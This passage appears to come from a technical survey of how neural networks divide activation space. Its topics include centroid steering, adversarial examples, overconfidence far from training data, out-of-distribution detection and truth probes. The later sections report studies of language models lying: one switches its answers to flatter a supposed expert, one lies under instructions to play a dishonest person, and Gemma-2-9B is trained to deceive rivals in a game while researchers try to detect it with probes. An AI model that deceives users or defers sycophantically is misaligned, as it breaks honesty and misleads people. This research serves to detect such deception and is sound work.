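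To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues move an activation x part of the way to a centroid μ, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμ. With α = 0.5 and the cat centroid as the target, (3.2, 1) becomes (4.1, 1), and the cat region's responsibility rises from 27% to 69%. The more common method, adding a direction, can overshoot. Adding (4, 0), the full step from the dog centroid to the cat centroid, to the same activation gives (7.2, 1), well beyond the cat centroid. Moving towards a centroid can't overshoot, but it removes other information. At α = 0.5, it halves every difference between the activation and the centroid, including any that the model uses to continue the sentence.

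Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. Representing activations by cluster centroids alone gave 1.3 to 1.5 times as much error as the full mixture with the same number of regions, so an activation's position within its region also carries information.

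### Testing the fitted regions

One set of tests concerned *localisation*, finding the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, so that replacing it changes the model's answer as intended. Three tasks involved a place's continent, language or country, and a fourth involved the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. With two models, that made eight comparisons. The main baseline was desiderata-based masking (DBM), a method that learns from examples which components of an activation to replace. Shafran and colleagues applied the same selection procedure to the components of their mixtures.

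| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of regions | DBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
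| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% |

The mixture beat DBM in five of the eight comparisons and the sparse autoencoders in all eight. However, the five wins over DBM are poor evidence for regions, because they all came from the tasks about places. On those tasks, a single factor analyser, which has one centroid and does not divide the space, scored as well as the mixture. Dividing the space did matter for the answer-position task, where a single factor analyser scored only about 35% in both models, but the mixture lost to DBM on that task. These tests also used separate mixtures with only 25 to 250 regions, fitted to the tasks' own training data, so they provide little evidence about the mixtures with thousands of regions.

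The steering tests did use the large mixtures. Shafran and colleagues gave the models the opening "I think that" and moved the activation towards randomly chosen centroids at various strengths. For comparison, they also steered by adding features from sparse autoencoders. Another language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the concept. The final score for each centroid or feature was the harmonic mean of these two ratings at its best strength. The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low.

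On Gemma-2-2B, the median score for centroids was about twice that for features. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, although the earlier of the two layers did worse. Mixtures with 32,000 regions were not consistently better than those with 1,000. Naming the concept in the prompt scored higher than both centroids and features. The centroids' advantage over features came from matching the concept better. Their fluency was slightly lower, averaging 0.84 to 0.95 compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for features, as one would expect if moving towards a centroid removes information about the sentence.

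A smaller test supports the idea that centroids work as locations. When the researchers added centroids to activations as if they were directions, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is harder to interpret, because the researchers took the feature descriptions from a public database but produced the centroid descriptions with their own procedure. A feature with an inaccurate description would score badly even if its effect were strong and consistent.

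### Whose regions are they?

Successful steering shows that the model's output depends on where the activation lies, but not that the model divides the space along the same borders as the fitted mixture. The researchers choose the number of regions in advance, and a clustering method set to produce 1,000 regions would divide even a featureless disc of points into that many. A stronger test would be to move an activation across the border between two fitted regions and check whether the output changes abruptly there, as it does at the edge of a stable region.

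A fitted region often covers only part of a concept. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and had a language model compare each with its three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The partition claim allows a category to have several regions, so these results are compatible with it, but they don't show whether "emotion" as a whole has a simple shape.

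Like the Euclidean score, experiments that move an activation part of the way to another may rely on points that no input produces. For example, the point halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length is only 71% as long as either. Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the length normal by moving along an arc and still found plateaus, so the shortening does not cause them. But activations along the arc may still point in directions that no input produces.

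A plateau in the output may not correspond to a category. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that natural activations may lie on a thin surface, and that later layers may return slightly displaced points to it. The output would then stay flat near every natural activation, including activations within a single category. A mixture of factor analysers does not solve this problem, because its responsibilities for each point always add up to 100%, so it assigns every point to some region, however badly the point fits.

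Replacing one natural activation with another avoids creating activations the network could never produce, but it changes more than the category. For example, replacing the activation for "very" with the one for "in" also changes the word's grammar and meaning. A clean test of whether the network uses these regions would need two natural activations that differ only in category, and it is not clear that such a pair exists for a category such as "dog".

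## Inputs near a boundary and inputs far from the training data

If categories are regions, a network should be least reliable near a border, where a small change can move an input into another region, and far from the training examples, where no data fixed the borders. Drawings on paper are a poor guide to both cases. With enough dimensions, an ordinary photograph can be very close to the edge of a huge region, and a network can classify an input that resembles nothing in its training data with almost complete confidence.

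### How a tiny change crosses a border

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people usually can't see the change, but the network gives it a different label. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, describe it as a point close to the original but on the other side of the *decision boundary*, the surface between decision regions.

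A single weighted sum shows how this can happen. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a network's score for "dog" against "cat" is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Someone changes every value by 0.01, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Each change moves the score by about 0.0001, but together they move it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That could take the probability of "dog" from 0.06% to 99.94%.

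Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the score would typically move by 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. Choosing the signs therefore makes the change almost 400 times as effective, which is why a network can classify an image correctly despite random noise and still misclassify it when a much fainter adversarial pattern is added.

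In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because small linear effects accumulate. They used the same idea to generate adversarial examples quickly. Their method calculates whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error.

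### Large regions with every image near the edge

In the example, the "dog" region is the half of input space where the score is positive. It is convex, connected and infinitely large. Yet a picture with a score of 5, or a probability of 99.3%, reaches the border if each value changes by 0.0033, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. As Swaminathan and Akgün point out, vulnerability to small changes doesn't imply that a region is fragmented. They were able to fill loops inside decision regions, and this result is compatible with every image having an adversarial example close to it.

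*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a square with sides 1 unit long, about 4% of the area lies within 0.01 of an edge. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, 87% of the volume lies that close to a face, and in 1,000 dimensions nearly all of it does. These figures don't show how close natural images are to the boundary of a region, because the images aren't spread evenly through it.

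Direction matters as well as distance. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* examined the boundary near test images in two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The boundary was almost flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few, and these few were largely the same for different images. The researchers collected 200 of the shared directions, out of 3,072 in the input space, and measured how much of the length of various changes lay within them:

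| Type of change | First network (LeNet) | Second network (NiN) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The noise lies in the curved directions only as much as chance predicts, √(200/3,072). Adversarial changes are concentrated in those directions, while the step from one photograph to another lies mostly outside them. A long straight line between two photographs can therefore stay inside a region that a very short adversarial step would leave.

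Burfitt and colleagues used adversarial examples to estimate the size of the boundary. They sampled points and counted how many had an adversarial example within a short distance, since a more crumpled boundary passes close to more points. Among convolutional networks trained with different settings on three image datasets, those with smaller boundaries classified more accurately. The relationship was less stable in fully connected networks, which are less suited to images.

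### Why the border is so close

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different polytopes, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This refutes the literal form of Goodfellow's explanation, which requires both pictures to lie in the same polytope, where the network is exactly linear. A looser form remains possible because the network usually applies similar maps in neighbouring polytopes, so small effects can still add up across many of them.

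Another explanation is that networks rely on features that are predictive but fragile. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel would give the right answer only about 52% of the time. But the sum of all the pixels differs by 100 on average and has a standard deviation of only 10, so it separates cats from dogs almost perfectly. Brightening every pixel in an average dog picture by 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation, raises the sum to that of an average cat picture. On this view, the network has learned a real regularity in its training data that people don't use.

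*On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers still debate the role of such features. The example also shows that this explanation is compatible with Goodfellow's, because it describes why training would produce weights that let small changes add up in the way Goodfellow describes.

Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, assume that natural images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The surface is like a sheet of paper in a room, with dots on it for dogs and cats. Early in training, the boundary between the two categories moves very close to the whole sheet. It then develops shallow bulges, so that it passes just below the dogs and just above the cats. Every dot is now on the correct side, but moving a dot slightly, straight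 off the paper, can take it across the boundary. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small, and why they look like static instead of like the other animal.

But leaving the surface can't fully explain adversarial examples, because a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues, cited in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), found them on the surface too. In their own account, Shamir and Melamed treat on-surface examples as a separate kind with very different properties.

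In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" behind adversarial examples, and they attribute them to the faint false readings that superposition produces. If 100 other features each have a cosine of 0.05 with the "dog" direction, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the reading for "dog" by 1, although nothing dog-like has changed. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that *adversarial training*, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, changed superposition. In ResNet-18 they tested only whether adversarial training changed superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples comes from toy models.

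Two papers from 2026 attribute adversarial vulnerability to dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that the sets of inputs a network perceives as one category have too many dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports experimental evidence that the number of input dimensions affects vulnerability, including to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Dimension can't be the complete explanation, because people also see high-dimensional images and adversarial changes rarely fool them.

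### Confidence far from the data

Most classifiers have no region for "none of the above", so a meaningless input still gets a label. One might hope that the network would at least assign it a low probability. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the opposite happens in almost every direction. The proof has three steps:

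1. A ReLU network divides input space into a finite number of polytopes.
2. Take any input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers, so that it travels outwards along a straight ray. Polytopes are convex, so the ray can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a last polytope and stay there.
3. The network is linear in the last polytope, so each score changes at a constant rate along the ray. Unless two categories tie for the fastest rate, one score pulls ahead without limit, and softmax turns its lead into a probability that approaches 100%.

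The only condition is that no two categories have identical weights in a polytope, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Suppose that one score rises by 0.1 with each step along a ray while the only other score stays at zero:

| Steps | First score | Probability of the first category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

This calculation doesn't depend on where the training examples are. The nearest-prototype rule has the same problem if its distances are converted into probabilities in the usual way. The static at (−400, −900) was only slightly closer to the dog prototype than to the cat prototype. But if the score is minus the squared distance, the rule gives "dog" a probability close to 1, because the squared distances differ by 3,224.

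*Radial basis function* networks avoid this by using scores built from terms such as e^(−d²), where d is the distance to a stored example. Far from all the stored examples, every such term is almost zero, so the static would get a probability of about a third for each animal. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks always approach equal probabilities far from the data. A classifier can therefore treat categories as bounded regions that leave some inputs outside all of them, although an ordinary ReLU network doesn't.

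The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because brightness has a maximum, which an image soon reaches when it is scaled up. So Hein and colleagues ran an experiment in which they multiplied pictures of random noise until four classifiers were 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three datasets. They then cut the values back to the permitted range to make the inputs valid images again, and the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

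Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give equal probabilities to all categories on noise, including noise altered to make the network confident. Networks trained this way on two of the datasets were never more than 95% confident about the enlarged and cut-back noise, but those trained on pictures of house numbers still exceeded 95% in half the cases. Training of this kind can't remove the confidence that the theorem guarantees farther out.

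Networks that predict a quantity instead of a category also continue their last linear piece indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained small ReLU networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. More examples improved the position of the linear pieces and cut the error by almost a factor of ten, but the number of pieces barely changed. The line doesn't bend beyond 3 because there are no training examples there. If the last piece passes through (3, 9) with a slope of 5.5, the network's answer at 10 is 47.5 instead of 100.

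### Drift towards a constant

In practice, unfamiliar inputs are more likely to be sketches, blurred photographs or reviews by new customers than enlarged copies of other inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on inputs like these across eight datasets of images and text. To measure how much the new inputs differed from the training inputs, they trained a separate model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to one constant answer.

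That constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without any input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each category in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common categories. The networks therefore became less confident as inputs became less like the training data, which looks like the opposite of what Hein's theorem predicts.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to shrinking activations. Suppose a unit has the weights (1, 0), a familiar photograph produces the activation (3, 0.5), and a sketch produces (0.5, 3). The two activations are equally long, but the unit's weighted sum is 3 for the photograph and only 0.5 for the sketch. If this happens in many layers, little of the sketch's signal reaches the output, and the biases determine the answer. In networks for digits and small photographs, the weighted sums in the later layers shrank as the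 researchers rotated the images or added noise. The output from the biases alone was also close to the constant answer.

The drift has exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits and pushed predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher and higher ages when they were speckled. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from customer reviews is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the reviews the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence anyway.

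The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues fix a direction and let the distance grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues change the direction and keep the inputs within an ordinary range. Suppose one of two class scores rises by 0.1 per step in the direction of a familiar photograph but by 0.001 per step in the direction of a sketch, while the other score stays at zero. After 50 steps, the probability of the first class is 99.3% in the photograph's direction and 51% in the sketch's. It also reaches 99.3% in the sketch's direction, but only after 5,000 steps, which is too far out for any valid image.

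At realistic distances from the training data, a network's confidence often falls only part of the way to chance. In Hein's experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on noise. Equal probabilities for all ten classes would have given a confidence of 10%.

If a network's output drifts towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, this is useful when the constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, any fixed label earns −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts these averages will decline, which earns 0. The networks did decline more often as the inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, which have no such option in training, never declined.

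### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* means flagging inputs that come from a different source, or belong to a different category, than the training data. If categories were compact regions in activation space, an obvious method would be to flag any input whose activation lies far from every category's centroid. To compare methods, researchers often set each method's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. That share would be 95% for a detector that cannot distinguish the two groups and 0% for a perfect one.

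Neural collapse, the gathering of each category's training points at their centroid, doesn't guarantee that inputs unlike the training data will land far from the centroids. The process that removes differences among dogs can also remove the differences between a dog and something else. Suppose a network sorts microscope slides of two kinds of tissue. One coordinate separates the two kinds, with centroids at (1, 0) and (5, 0), and the other could indicate that a picture isn't a slide. A satellite photograph might start at (1, 8), far from both centroids. Since every training picture is a slide, the second coordinate doesn't help predict the labels, and training may shrink it. If later layers multiply it by 0.01, the photograph moves to (1, 0.08), almost exactly at the first category's centroid.

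Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied how networks handle inputs far from their training data, using eight datasets that each cover a single domain, such as tissue slides, satellite images or food. In six of them, activations varied in about as many directions as there were categories, so the network had kept little except what separates the labels. In photographs of rubbish and of rocks, which vary widely within each category, the number of directions was about 13 times the number of categories for rubbish and 62 times for rocks. Standard networks could fail to flag more than half of the inputs from completely different domains.

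In 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets, unfamiliar inputs to the collapsed networks still produced more activity outside the main directions than familiar ones did. This signal was too faint for the usual distance measures to detect, though Yang and colleagues don't rule out that another measure could.

Yang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a network that had learned from varied images without labels. Detection based on its activations missed only 1.09% of inputs from other domains, but 81.21% of inputs from new categories within the same domain. The activations distinguished a tissue slide from a satellite photograph, but not one tissue from another. Further training on a single domain reduced the number of directions and generally made detection worse. Tětková and colleagues found that fine-tuning made categories more convex, so training that gives categories a simpler shape can also make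 it harder to detect inputs that don't belong to them.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues trained networks both to predict the usual labels and to reproduce the part of DINOv2's activations that does not separate the categories. In a ResNet-50, the share of inputs from other domains that passed fell by 10.78 to 12.87 percentage points, depending on the distance measure, with no loss of accuracy on the labels.

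Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about compactness. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with center loss, Wen and colleagues' training term that pulls each example towards the centre of its class. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) cites collapse as the cause of a failure to detect unfamiliar images with very simple structure.

Some of the best detectors nevertheless exploit collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, measure the distance from an input's activation to every centroid, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. A familiar input is close to one centroid and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one tends to be far from all of them. With ten categories, for example, a familiar input might have one distance of 1 and nine of 10, which gives a variance of 7.29. An unfamiliar one might have one distance of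 7 and nine of 8, which gives a variance of 0.09. Kim and Yoon's detector combines this variance with the distance to the nearest centroid. They report the best results among the methods they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and better results on CIFAR-10 than other detectors that use the same kind of distance.

Their explanation relies on collapse, since it assumes that familiar inputs stay close to their own centroid and that all centroids are equally far apart. The second assumption fails for one of the transformers in the study, which has only 768 dimensions for a thousand categories. Kim and Yoon found a smaller difference in variance for that model.

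These results conflict less than they appear to. CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of picture, so a network needs a wide range of features to sort them, and an unfamiliar picture can differ from the training data in many of those features. A network trained on tissue slides does not need to keep features that distinguish slides from other pictures. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) likewise describes how collapse separates the categories clearly but may discard features that the network would need for new kinds of input. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that many detectors based on collapse assume a clear difference in angle between familiar and unfamiliar activations. Whether a compact region excludes unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on where the network maps those inputs, which measurements of the training points cannot show.

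### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

A common explanation of generalisation is that a new image of a dog lies between dog images in the training data, so the network can *interpolate* to get the answer. For an input outside the range of the data, it would have to *extrapolate*, which is harder. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this explanation in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Under their strict definition, a network interpolates only if the input lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points.

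With many dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training points with 3,072 independent coordinates. A new point has a 99.8% chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values on any one coordinate, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so on all of them. Even then, it may lie outside the hull, which fills only part of the box formed by those ranges. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of training points must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before new points usually fall inside the hull. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

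One might expect the activations of a trained network to be better organised. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-18, whose last hidden layer has 512 units. They chose some of the coordinates at random and counted how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images:

| Number of coordinates | Random combinations of pixels | Untrained network | Trained network |
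|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

A point inside the hull of the training images on all 512 coordinates is also inside it on any 30 of them, so even after training, at most about 1% of new images lie inside the hull for the whole layer.

A point can be outside the convex hull of the training data and still be very close to training points. If a thousand training points lie on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. A new point on the circle falls just outside one of the polygon's edges, however near its neighbours are. Measured along the circle, though, it lies between two training points.

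Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used an autoencoder to find such coordinates for the last hidden layer of typical networks. Only a few were necessary, and better models needed fewer. In these coordinates, most test points lay inside the hull, but closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classification requires significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 learned features, so the answer depends on the choice of coordinates. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the convex-hull definition but close to interpolation along the surface on which the data lie.

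The hull results rule out the idea that networks generalise in input space by filling in between training images pixel by pixel. In activation space, they support the earlier objection that convexity alone would let a learner identify almost none of the dogs it will meet. They aren't evidence against regions based on closeness, because the nearest-prototype rule extends each region far beyond the hull of its examples.

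Closeness helps only where training has arranged the space suitably. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then gave it all ten. The study assigned each input coordinates based on how its output would respond to small changes in the weights, rather than on its activations. The trained digits formed clear clusters in these coordinates, while 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Sorscher and colleagues' network could place new categories usefully, but it had trained on a thousand categories instead of five.

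Sometimes a change of coordinates turns extrapolation into interpolation. A network that learns sin x from values of x between 0 and 10 has no examples near x = 100. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) replaces x with the pair (sin x, cos x), which puts every value of x on the same circle, so that 100 falls among the training points. The training data can't establish that this choice is right, because infinitely many processes fit any finite stretch of data as closely as one likes and then diverge outside it. The person who picks the coordinates and the type of model is choosing among those processes.

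## The same category in a changed context

An input can also be unfamiliar because its context has changed. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is true in a textbook, in a quiz, and in a conversation with someone who has asked to hear only lies. If a language model represents true statements as a region, a boundary that separates them from false ones in one setting should also do so in the others. Researchers have tested this for truth more than for any other category, partly because a boundary that worked in every setting could serve as a lie detector.

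### The objection to truth probes

A *truth probe* is trained to tell true statements from false ones by their activations. Researchers feed a language model statements with known truth values and record the activation for the last word of each, since the model computes the activations for earlier words without using later ones.

The dispute over what such probes detect goes back to Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt an earlier team's probes for LLaMA 30B, trained them on statements about several topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on a topic left out of the training. Accuracy was between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. When they tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, which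 is worse than guessing.

A probe that detected only which words belong together would give a sentence and its negation the same label. If it classified 82% of the original sentences correctly, it would classify only 18% of their negations correctly. The measured accuracies lie between 18% and chance, so reliance on word associations could explain part of the failure. Adding the original scientific sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

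Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some property that accompanies truth in the training sentences. They accept that more varied training would probably produce better probes. But they argue that the labels can never rule out every other property that happens to match them, so the probes may still make mistakes on the next unfamiliar kind of sentence.

### Truth and expectation in two dimensions

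Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 if the statement is what the user expects to hear and −1 if it isn't. In training, users ask ordinary questions and expect true answers, so true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). In the test, the user has asked the model to play a liar, so true statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1).

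A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding the results. A common measure of its success is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

| Weights | Training scores, true and false | Test scores, true and false | AUROC in the test |
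|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 and −3 | −1 and 1 | 0 |

All three probes classify every training example correctly. Training usually favours small weights, which here means weighting the two coordinates equally. If expectation changed the activations more than truth did, it would get the larger weight. Yet true statements occupy the right-hand half of the plane in both settings, so a vertical boundary would separate them from false ones in both.

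### Three explanations of a failed probe

In that example the region stays where it is, but the probe has the wrong boundary. A probe could also fail because the region moves with the context, so that true and false statements remain separate but in different places. Or there may be no stable region, and true and false statements become mixed in the new context.

One experiment can help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers keep the old probe fixed, fit a second probe to labelled statements from the new context, and fit a third to labelled statements from both contexts. They then test all three on statements that were not used to train any of them.

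| Explanation | Old probe in the new context | Probe fitted in the new context | One probe fitted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Fails | Works | Works in both |
| Region moves | Fails | Works | Usually fails in at least one |
| No stable region | Fails | Fails | Fails in the new context |

A probe can work in both contexts even when the category's region has moved. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one context but at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the other. A probe with the weights (1, 1) works in both because it adds two separate signals. A stricter test is to try the probe in a third context that played no part in the fitting. A shared boundary should work there too, but a sum of signals specific to the first two contexts would not be expected to.

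### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues made most of these comparisons in Llama-3.3-70B for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They added two sets of lies in which the truth differs from what the user expects.

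For the *sycophantic* set, they asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message in which a supposed expert endorsed a particular answer. They counted the model as lying if it changed its answer to agree with the expert, and as honest if the expert had endorsed the answer it first gave. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases.

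The *expectation-inverted* set contains true and false statements that follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
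| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All the sets together | Each set | About as high as the best single-set probe |

The old probes failed on the two sets of lies, but probes fitted to those sets worked, and so did a joint probe. These results are evidence that a region exists, and they favour the explanation that the old probes learned the wrong boundary over the explanation that the region moved. Ying and colleagues conclude that activation space contains truth directions ranging in generality from some that work for all the sets to some that work for only one. A probe trained on one set can combine several of these directions, and may then fail on other sets even though a more general direction exists.

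The joint probe's high AUROCs don't quite establish a single region of honest statements, however. In the two-dimensional example, a false statement that the user expects lies at (−1, 1). It counts as a lie in the sycophantic set but as honest in the expectation-inverted set. A probe with the weights (1, 2) still ranks every set correctly:

| Set | Score of an honest statement | Score of a lie |
|---|---|---|
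| Ordinary questions | 3 | −3 |
| Sycophantic | 3 | 1 |
| Expectation-inverted | 1 | −1 |

The AUROC is 1 in each set, but no single threshold works for all three. Ying and colleagues also report accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00 for one direction fitted to all the sets, which is better evidence of a shared boundary. But that boundary marks honesty as they define it, which in one set is the opposite of truth.

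The work also corrects an argument for separate regions. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes from different tasks were nearly at right angles and concluded that models have several unrelated notions of truth. But probes at such angles can still give almost identical scores when activations hardly vary along most axes. For example, probes with the weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of only 0.04. If activations vary by about 1 along the first axis and by 0.01 along the other two, the probes give almost identical scores because their large weights apply to coordinates that barely change.

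Ying and colleagues therefore adjusted the cosine for how much the activations vary in each direction. The adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This result is partly expected, because the adjusted cosine equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test examples, and probes whose scores rise and fall together tend to succeed together.

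Training a model to act as an assistant seems to change the geometry. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

A general truth direction may also be easier to detect than to use to change a model's output. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a layer's output and measured how much more probable the right answer became relative to a wrong one. Most directions specific to one set raised this relative probability slightly, while the general direction lowered it slightly. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the claim that the model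 uses the boundary would be false for the general boundary.

### A secret bit

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the researcher controls the correct answer. The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally, while giving a rival the other number. The true number and the number the model should say always differ with rivals but always match with allies, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the two.

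Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the number, but the ally-only probe's score had followed what the model was supposed to say.

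A linear probe could not have achieved the second result using only the speaker's role and the required answer. The true number matches the required answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals, and no straight boundary can separate the true numbers in that pattern. The activations must therefore carry the true number in some other way. But the joint probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

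According to Jayabahu, Bürger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in negated sentences. A truth direction learned from affirmative sentences alone mixes truth with a signal that depends on whether a sentence is negated, and adding negated sentences to the training data separates the two. This would help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results.

Refitting a probe in every context can create the same confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. The probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For one instruction, both probes classified every ally conversation correctly, but on rivals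 the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

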